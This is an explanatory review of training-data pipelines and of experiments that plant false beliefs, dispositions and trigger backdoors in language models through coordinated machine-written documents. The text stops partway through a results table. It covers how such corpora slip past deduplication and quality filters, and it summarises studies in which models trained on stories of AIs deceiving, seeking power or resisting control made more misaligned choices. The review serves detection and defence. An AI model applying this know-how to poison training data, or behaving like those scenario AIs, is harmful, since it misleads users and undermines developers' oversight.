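# Detecting coordinated machine-written text before it enters AI training data

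## How web text becomes training data, and what a coordinated corpus is

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of documents to continue text. Most of those documents come from the public web, where anyone can publish. Language models are now cheap enough to run that anyone can also publish thousands of articles, forum answers or reviews that push the same claims in different words. A *coordinated corpus* is a body of documents that look independent but come from one source or plan and push the same claims. If such a corpus gets into the training data, the model may repeat its claims as if they were common knowledge.

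How far can such text shift what a model says and treats as true, and can anyone find it before training starts? Science has had a similar problem since the 2010s with paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fake or low-quality research papers. Investigators have learned to spot these papers by their style, odd citations and reused templates. Whether those methods also work on web text depends a good deal on how web pages are turned into training data.

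### From web page to token

Collecting web text starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Most open training datasets begin from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that releases its copies to the public in regular snapshots. Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 snapshot. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the crawler. It had visited the rest before, which is one reason the archive as a whole contains many duplicates.

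Very little crawled web text reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the losses in detail. Its developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, with nothing later than December 2024, and reduced them as follows.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
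| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

So roughly one captured document in eighty contributed anything to the training mix.

*Text extraction* comes before all of this filtering. A saved page is mostly code, menus and other clutter, so a tool has to pull out the readable text. The Olmo developers used Resiliparse, and *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, used trafilatura.

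*Rule-based filters* then remove documents based on surface features. The Olmo developers removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves, or contained stock spam phrases. A *language filter* keeps documents in the chosen language. In the FineWeb pipeline, a small classifier guesses the language, and a document counts as English if it scores at least 0.65; about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass. None of these rules tests whether a document is true, so a tidy essay built on a false claim can pass them all.

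*Deduplication*, the removal of exact or near copies, took three passes. The Olmo developers first computed a short code, or hash, from each document's text and removed every document whose hash had already appeared, which cut 67% of the pool. Next they used MinHash, a technique that estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing them in full, and kept only the most recent page in each cluster of near-identical pages. Finally they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each.

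Deduplication is the stage most relevant to coordinated text because it is the only one that compares the wording of documents with each other. Every other filter examines documents one at a time. But deduplication only looks for shared wording, so it treats two hundred articles that make the same claim in different words as distinct. Repetition alone doesn't count against a text either. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which a high number of copies was a weak sign of good quality, presumably because people copy what they find useful.

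A *quality classifier* is a small model that scores the surviving documents so that builders can drop the low scorers or use the high scorers more than once. The Olmo developers trained theirs to separate ordinary web text from a set of good examples. These examples came from a collection of plain-language explanations and from OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat, which are collections of chatbot conversations and instructions in which language models wrote much of the text. Nothing in that training would lead the classifier to score fluent machine-written prose lower than other text, and it may well score it higher.

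The last step is *mixing*, in which the builders decide how much of each kind of text to use. For Olmo 3, they sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. They then trained many tiny models on different blends and used the results to predict the best topic proportions for the full-size model. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and only 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

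Other builders follow much the same steps, but small differences between them leave traces in the text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, took three datasets that different teams had made from Common Crawl by similar methods, and trained a classifier to identify which one a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only two datasets, the classifier was right 88% of the time and two machine-learning researchers 63%. Text generated by models trained on these datasets carried the same traces. Regularities too faint for a reader to notice can therefore pass from a corpus into a model, but a classifier can sometimes detect them before training. However, these were traces of formatting, vocabulary and subject matter across whole datasets, and detecting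 them is very different from finding a few thousand planted pages inside one.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that this pipeline's filters work on whole documents and have no component meant to detect adversarial text. They estimate that a comment planted on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of getting all the way through. At that rate, millions of comments would get through if they were planted across billions of pages.

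### What the model does with it

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into *tokens*, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The tokenizer for Arcee AI's Trinity Large model has 200,000 possible tokens and averages about 4.8 bytes, or roughly five characters, of English per token.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Many developers add a shorter stage, often called *midtraining*, on selected material. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering. The later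 stages, called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant through example conversations and rewards for good answers.

A coordinated corpus on the open web mostly enters training data during pretraining. Each document gets the least human attention at this stage because three billion documents are too many for people to read.

### Machine-written, low quality, coordinated

People who worry about "AI slop" in training data tend to run three properties together. They come apart easily.

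Machine-written text is text produced wholly or mainly by a language model. Model makers now produce it deliberately and in vast amounts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens when it prepared the model's training data. About 6.5 trillion of them came from web pages. Software picked good pages and a model rewrote them, for instance as questions and answers or to read more like a teacher's explanation. The full data mix was 20 trillion tokens, so a rule against machine-written text would exclude much of it.

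*It's All Training* (2026) uses SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Even after post-training, a small model trained on web data trailed the version trained on SYNTH by double digits.

This text is coordinated in the everyday sense, because it comes from a single source with a single plan. It differs from a coordinated corpus in that it does not pose as the work of thousands of unconnected people and does not exist to push a claim. The maker also knows where it came from and can remove it.

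Low-quality text that is neither machine-written nor coordinated is common on the web. Mansour and Heckel reproduce one passage from C4, a dataset based on a 2019 crawl, that introduces Jamie Oliver as "a famous CHEF from the UK", promises to teach the reader "scramble eggs" in three national styles, and ends in capitals. A blogger almost certainly wrote it. The passage is careless but harmless, and it is not part of a campaign.

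Coordinated text existed before language models, and it need not be machine-written or of poor quality. The best-measured example is Chinese state media. The state scripts and curates articles that then appear in many outlets, and people have written most of them to a professional standard. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for this material in CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset, by matching runs of five words. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. A detector, which scores how likely a text is to be machine-written, would not help to find this material, and a quality classifier would have little reason to reject it.

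The target is text that is both machine-written and coordinated, whatever its quality. Neither property is a good filter alone. Filtering out all machine-written text would remove AI developers' own synthetic data and a growing share of honest web pages. Filtering out all coordinated text, loosely defined, would remove wire stories, press releases and government notices, which nobody would want to purge. The combination is more specific and more worrying, because a coordinated campaign can use machine writing to repeat one claim across many differently worded texts. A campaign with a small staff used to have to copy and paste, and deduplication catches copies. The CulturaX audit could match state media by its wording because the articles shared wording.

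Existing filters already remove a lot of low-quality text, which helps when a campaign produces it, but a detection method that relies on low quality will miss campaigns that were made more carefully.

### Trained in, or looked up

A chatbot can repeat a false claim for two reasons, and the answers can look identical. The claim may have been in its training data, which made the model more likely to produce it. Or the chatbot may have searched the web while answering and summarised a page that contained the claim.

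Companies treat training and search as separate channels. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for pages it may train on and another, OAI-SearchBot, for pages that may appear in search results. Site owners can allow one and refuse the other in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. But if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

Search and training differ much more in their remedies than in their crawlers. Search draws on a list of pages, and a company can remove a page from that list. OpenAI's search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change to a site's robots.txt file, and a company that decides to block a propaganda site from its own search can presumably move at a similar pace. A trained model has no entry to delete for a site, because the site's influence is spread across billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned.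 A developer can train the model further to answer differently, but Graf and colleagues warn that fixing bad pretraining data may require retraining from scratch. For Olmo 3, developing the base model took over 90% of the total compute.

Text also takes longer to reach a model through training than through live search. Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of 2024, and its report came out in December 2025. A page published in early 2025 could not have reached the model through that text, but it could have appeared in a live search within days.

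This is why evidence that text reaches chatbots through search does not show that it also reaches them through training, or the reverse. Investigators first documented articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published propaganda in huge volume, in chatbots' search results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later reported them in Common Crawl itself. Detection before training deals with the training route, where mistakes have lasting effects.

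### Why paper mills are the obvious comparison

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of paper mills as "contract-cheating organisations" that supply undeclared help with manuscripts and publications. A mill makes up a study, writes the paper and sells it, or a place in its author list, to a researcher who needs publications. The paper cites estimates of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years and mill income of tens of millions of dollars a year. After buying the journal publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected papers in two years and closed 19 journals.

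The output of paper mills resembles a coordinated corpus because of how the mills work. They have to write quickly, so they appear to use *template reuse*, in which ready-made sentences stay the same and only some terms change, such as the name of a gene or cancer. They have to hide the papers' common origin, so each paper has its own author list, often of people who have never worked together. They also tend to cite their own papers, possibly as an extra service to paying clients. Investigators can detect reused sentences through *stylometry*, the practice of inferring who or what wrote a text from measurable features of its wording. They can find implausible author groups and citations among a mill's own papers by examining many papers together. These methods don't require proof that any single paper is false, which is useful because checking a claim is usually harder than checking a pattern.

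The comparison with paper mills is imperfect. Mills sell authorship to customers who don't care what the papers conclude, so the papers share a method of production but not a message. A propaganda corpus does have a message, which should give investigators something else to look for. But scientific papers come with named authors, institutions, references and figures, and journals can investigate and retract them. Retractions give researchers labelled examples, such as the 2,202 retracted papers on which Scancar and colleagues trained their classifier. After text extraction, a web page may be only prose and a URL, and no one has compiled a register of retracted web pages.

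### Hits, false alarms and rare targets

Claims about detection come with three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and it depends on how common the true cases were to begin with:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

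In one test, the classifier of Scancar and colleagues flagged 239 of 276 paper-mill papers, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly passed 263 of 275 presumed genuine papers, a specificity of 96%. These are good figures, but if the same rates held across 100,000 documents, a larger share of the flags would be false as the target became rarer.

| True cases per 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
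|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,700 | 3,600 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 870 | 3,960 | 18% |
| 100 | 87 | 3,996 | 2% |

The top row matches Scancar and colleagues' estimate for cancer research, a precision of about 0.7 if one paper in ten comes from a mill. The bottom row is probably closer to the web, where a single campaign is unlikely to make up even one page in a thousand. The test is the same in every row. It did better on a second set of papers, with a specificity of 99%, but even that would raise the precision in the bottom row to only about 8%.

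A test that wrongly flags 4% of innocent pages would flag nearly 390 million of them if run over the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after deduplication. Dataset builders can tolerate this because each wrong flag loses them only a page, and Olmo 3's developers left out about two thirds of those documents anyway. So many wrong flags would be intolerable in science, where a flag is nearly an accusation.

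## Experiments that plant beliefs with machine-written documents

The most direct way to test whether a coordinated corpus can change what a model treats as true is to write one and train a model on it. Safety researchers now do this routinely, for reasons that have little to do with propaganda. They may want a model to hold a false belief during a test, or they may need a model with a known flaw so that others can practise finding it. They use *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training a model further on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. When these researchers write that a model "believes" a claim, they mean that it behaves as if the claim were true.

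### How researchers build a false world

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method's strengths and limits. Each experiment began with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at Fibonacci ratios. Its description included a discoverer called Elena Marconi, an Oxford analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans from Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund that had used the effect to improve its predictions.

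A language model then listed the types of document that such a world might contain, like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and criticised and revised its drafts. It produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim, which came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per claim.

The team mixed the planted documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta, to predict the text of the mixture. They included the web documents, and put a short tag at the start of each planted document, because without these measures the model brought up the false claim in unrelated conversations. For comparison, the team also tried stating claims in the model's prompt and *mechanistic editing*, which changes the weights that seem to store a fact.

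### Testing how deep a belief goes

A model that repeats a false claim when asked about it may only be parroting. Slocum and colleagues therefore used three kinds of test to measure *belief depth*, which is how far a model treats a planted claim like something it learned in ordinary pretraining.

*Generality* tests check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

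*Robustness* tests check whether the model keeps the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that its recent training had contained a falsehood and told it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

Tests of *internal representation* use probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity as it processes a statement. Researchers train a standard probe to separate true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then check whether it classifies the planted claim as true or false. A stricter, "adversarial" probe searches for any single direction in the model's activity that separates planted falsehoods from truths.

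The team planted 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example | How the planted belief fared |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The model used and defended it; the strict probe missed every case |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The model used and defended it; the strict probe missed three cases in five |
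| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | The model mostly used and defended it; the strict probe caught it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used it less and often gave way; the strict probe caught it |

The first row makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is, because many of the false claims in that row were that some surprising recent event had not happened, which the untrained model already treated as plausible.

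Models partly adopted even the beliefs that were hardest to plant. For example, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the model gave to the false answer before training on the documents was a good predictor of how well the training would plant the belief.

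Even when Slocum and colleagues let a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens and urged it to question its own knowledge, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held the false beliefs as firmly as smaller ones or more so. A model trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Models tended to abandon claims placed in the prompt when challenged, and mechanistic editing performed poorly throughout.

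In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reused the four classes on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a different way of reading its internal activity. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared there. The words appeared when a trained model processed false claims in general, but not when it processed the one claim its training documents had promoted.

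### What makes the documents work

The most useful part of Slocum and colleagues' work for detection is an appendix in which they varied the documents and measured how the resulting belief changed. They started with a poor set of documents that sometimes contradicted the master description, reinforced the claim only vaguely and had unfilled placeholders where names should go. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened the belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

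The apparent credibility of the source had almost no effect. Belief was about the same whether the team rewrote the corpus with real and respected people and institutions, with believable invented ones, or with none. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened belief on some tests, but that rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The team also varied how many different prompts produced the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. At the low end, where every document paraphrased the same description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but was much less likely to use the claim in other reasoning.

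Warnings had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models trained on documents that flag their own claim as false came to believe the claim. According to a news report on that work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted even when the documents were presented as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, which named the true answer, cut the belief rate to 39.9% on average. A fact-check in the training data that repeats a rumour in order to deny it could therefore make a model more likely to believe the rumour.

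*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides independent evidence on consistency from small models trained from scratch. The training data contained thousands of mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. When one false rule produced all the errors of a type, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. The result is modest, but it is in the same direction as the appendix's. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random, models did prefer the truth to one consistent false rule of another kind, and Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier explanation of why consistency matters.

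A corpus does not need to look authoritative to be effective, so a campaign could evade a filter for fake prestige by dropping the prestige, without weakening its effect. Agreement between documents is much harder to give up, because the effect depends on it. A program can also look for this agreement, if it compares what the documents claim and not only how they word it.

Agreement alone doesn't show that documents were planted, because true documents also agree. Millions of unconnected pages put the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Agreement would be more suspicious on unfamiliar details with no origin outside the group, such as the same unknown economist and the same 14 million trades. Varied documents plant deeper beliefs than paraphrases do, so the documents in the most effective corpus would share claims but very little wording, and deduplication misses documents like these.

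The finding on credibility also doesn't establish how models treat conflicting sources. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to favour sources that looked reliable. Their own training mixture contained no documents contradicting the planted beliefs, so it couldn't test whether models favour the more credible of two conflicting sources.

### When false statements compete with true ones

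In *Layer of Truth*, first posted in October 2025, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) took 52 well-known facts and gave each a plausible wrong answer, such as tiger instead of cheetah for the fastest animal. They wrote up both versions in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias, social media and academic prose. They then further pretrained four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of the true and false texts.

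| False share of the statements | Answers that matched the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of unclear answers barely changed, so the models were replacing one answer with another, not just answering less clearly. The changes were also abrupt, with a model's preference staying the same through a long stretch of training and then switching within a short one. When the mixture contained only false statements, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but at its stated 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million.

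Abrupt flips make the problem harder to catch by testing a model periodically as it trains, since a clean result is weak evidence about the next checkpoint. But the set-up was extreme. The training text consisted entirely of statements about the 52 facts, with no ordinary web text, and it damaged the models. After about 1,000 steps, their attempts to justify a false answer broke down into loops and fragments, and their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. The top row of the table is the closest to the web, where true statements about cheetahs vastly outnumber false ones, and in that row the models rarely came to favor the falsehood.

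A model that learns to give a false answer may not rely on it in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements per fact of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game, a fixed program then picked a capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on matching true statements. The training statements followed templates and made absurd claims, so this result fits what Slocum and colleagues found about variety and plausibility. Counting wrong answers can therefore exaggerate how much a falsehood affects a model's behavior.

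### Machine-written documents in pretraining itself

All of these experiments except Krestnikov's begin with a model that has already had most of its training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took the more expensive approach of including planted documents from the start of pretraining. They tested whether a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly comes to behave badly itself.

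The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got unfiltered data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI. The other two each got the unfiltered data plus a set of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI chose well, and in the other it deceived people, sought power or resisted control. The documents' formats included research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction.

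The test put each model in the position of an AI assistant with two possible actions, one misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers and users would want. The planted documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not those in another 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, uncovered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
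| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the table that machine-written text can change a model's dispositions, not only its factual beliefs, when it makes up 1% of ordinary pretraining data. The row above it is much weaker evidence, because the same amount of text about bad behaviour added six points on the scenarios it covered and nothing on the others. Perhaps the web already contains so much fiction and commentary about dangerous AI that more of it adds little. If so, a corpus has the most effect when the rest of the data lacks similar content.

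Post-training narrowed the gap between the models but did not close it. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining also behaved better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

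In a separate run, the researchers left the pretraining data unchanged and added the documents about good behaviour only in a final billion tokens. This used about a tenth as much planted text, and 15.2% of the model's choices were misaligned after post-training, compared with 13.2% under the full treatment. Documents about misaligned AI also did lasting harm when added late. The results come from two-option questions, with only one run per condition because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

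### Whether planted beliefs survive later training

A planted disposition can be real and still be easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an egalitarian charter for assigning ships to routes in an invented trading world. They then gave it example assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

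Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between what a model professes and how later training changes it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating on a task's scoring, as acceptable. The model passed tests of belief adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. But when later training taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. The documents should have prevented this by stopping the model from associating cheating with being a bad AI. When the documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, a connection the model had no reason to make already, later training did bring those views out. Planted documents therefore seem better at creating new associations than at breaking existing ones.

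How reassuring this is depends on what the later training contains. In the ship experiment, the overriding examples covered the same task as the planted documents. Ordinary post-training teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and it is unlikely to contain 164 examples that contradict a false story about a provincial election. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applied Tice and colleagues' approach to larger models and heavier post-training. Differences between the models lasted in multiple-choice tests and in some kinds of chat, but in Jose and Stastny's summary, the effects often failed to survive further post-training or to carry over to more realistic tests.

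### From the laboratory to the open web

The laboratory designs favour the planted text in several ways, most of all by concentrating it. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' mixture pushed one claim. Their 20 million tokens would make up about one token in 300,000 of Olmo 3's final training mix. To reach the 1% that Tice and colleagues used, a campaign would need some 59 billion tokens in that mix, or well over 100 million documents of the length Slocum and colleagues used. A state can reach such a share within one language, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese state media in CulturaX, but a small group could not easily do so. Experiments that vary both the share and the number of planted documents can test whether the share is the right measure, or whether a fixed number of documents is enough however large the rest of the data.

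Late training also exaggerates the effect, though perhaps not by much. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, showed that training a finished assistant on synthetic documents can make it worse at telling what is real. After training on documents about unrelated subjects, one model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being a real person, up from 1%. Some apparent planted beliefs might therefore reflect a general tendency to accept false claims. Nutter and colleagues tested this by training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting changes to the finished assistant. This avoided most of the damage, and the assistant still adopted the false beliefs, scoring 82 compared with 93 after direct training. The tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their documents also removes much of the problem. The beliefs are therefore probably not an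 artefact of training a finished assistant, but neither test mixed the documents with trillions of other tokens.

Training data from the web would also include what people have already written about a famous fact, and the 10% row in *Layer of Truth* suggests that a campaign to deny such a fact would mostly fail. For a claim about a recent or obscure event, there may be no existing text to contradict it. Slocum and colleagues found such claims the easiest to plant and the hardest to tell from real knowledge.

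It is less clear whether these findings extend from single facts to an ideology. Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation that their work did not cover connected systems of belief or claims about what is good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer. They gave models different documents about the character an assistant should have, followed by identical finetuning, and the models could end up with different values. But those documents described the assistant itself, unlike propaganda about a war or an election.

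The most lifelike test used real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained separate versions of a model on the posts, on corrected versions of them and on neutral text. They then asked each for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The model trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some of the answers repeated the story without the false number.

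Planting a story is closer to how propaganda works than planting a false fact about a capital city, because an ideology consists largely of stories and emphases that no single false sentence contains. But this experiment planted only one story, and the posts made up nearly 2% of a very small training run. Waight and colleagues came closest to testing a whole body of political writing, in an experiment with Llama 2 and Chinese state media that is best discussed alongside their audit of real training data.

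## Experiments on how much planted text is needed

Researchers disagree about whether the amount of planted text a campaign needs is closer to a fixed share of a model's training data or a fixed number of documents. If it is a fixed share, the campaign must plant more text each time developers collect more data. If it is a fixed number, the amount stays the same, and larger crawls offer more places to publish it.

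Most earlier experiments set a *poison rate*, the share of training tokens that comes from planted text, on the assumption that this share matters. A typical rate was 0.1%, which would require a campaign to plant about 6 billion tokens in Olmo 3's final training mix. That is out of reach for a small group.

### A hidden trigger from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so the 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in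 total.

The documents gave the models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then hundreds of random tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as success.

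With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard run and 0.00016% of those in the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a half-trained model, Pythia 6.9B, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. In finetuning, GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 examples to learn the same switch reliably, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

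This is good evidence about hidden triggers, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can change a model's answers to factual questions. All the documents taught one simple rule about a phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so almost nothing else in the data contradicted it. A false claim about a war or a vaccine has to compete with everything else people have written on the subject.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. They did run a small simulation, finetuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and this almost eliminated the switch to German. The simulation was a harsh test, though, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and real post-training would not target a trigger that nobody knew about.

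Many reports of the 250-document result overlook these limits. Even the specialist paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the result among findings that planted behaviours survive post-training. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as a target when estimating how many web pages an attacker would have to reach, although their own training experiments plant opinions, not triggers.

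### Evidence that dilution matters

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *Hubble* that planted text's share of the training data matters more than its absolute amount. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Into the data they inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, repeating each one up to 256 times. On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the same insertions less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion.

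Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their results show that the number of copies isn't the only factor, but they don't show that a corpus five times as large needs five times as many copies, as strict proportionality would imply.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In *Hubble*, the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Souly and colleagues' main comparison increased model size and data together, and they acknowledge that the greater sensitivity of large models could have cancelled out the dilution of the planted text. But they also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of data, and this fourfold difference in clean text had little effect.

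The two teams also measured different things. A backdoor whose effect is four times the threshold for success could weaken considerably and still count as a success. Recall of the details of one biography among thousands is a more sensitive measure, so it would show the effect of dilution sooner.

The timing of insertion also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers, who control the order of training data, put sensitive material early. A campaign on the open web has little control over when a model trains on its pages.

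### Planting a preference between companies

Graf and colleagues ran training experiments that more closely resemble propaganda. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The answers gave varied reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. For each run, they repeated 40 of these texts about one pair of companies in the pretraining data until the texts reached a poison rate of 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%.

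They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest. They compared the probability each model gave to an unseen answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. Models trained without planted text gave the answer favouring the promoted company the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time, so the planted text did not have to overcome a strong existing preference.

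After pretraining, the researchers turned each model into an assistant by finetuning it on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table gives the percentage-point increase in preference for the promoted company, measured before and after this finetuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
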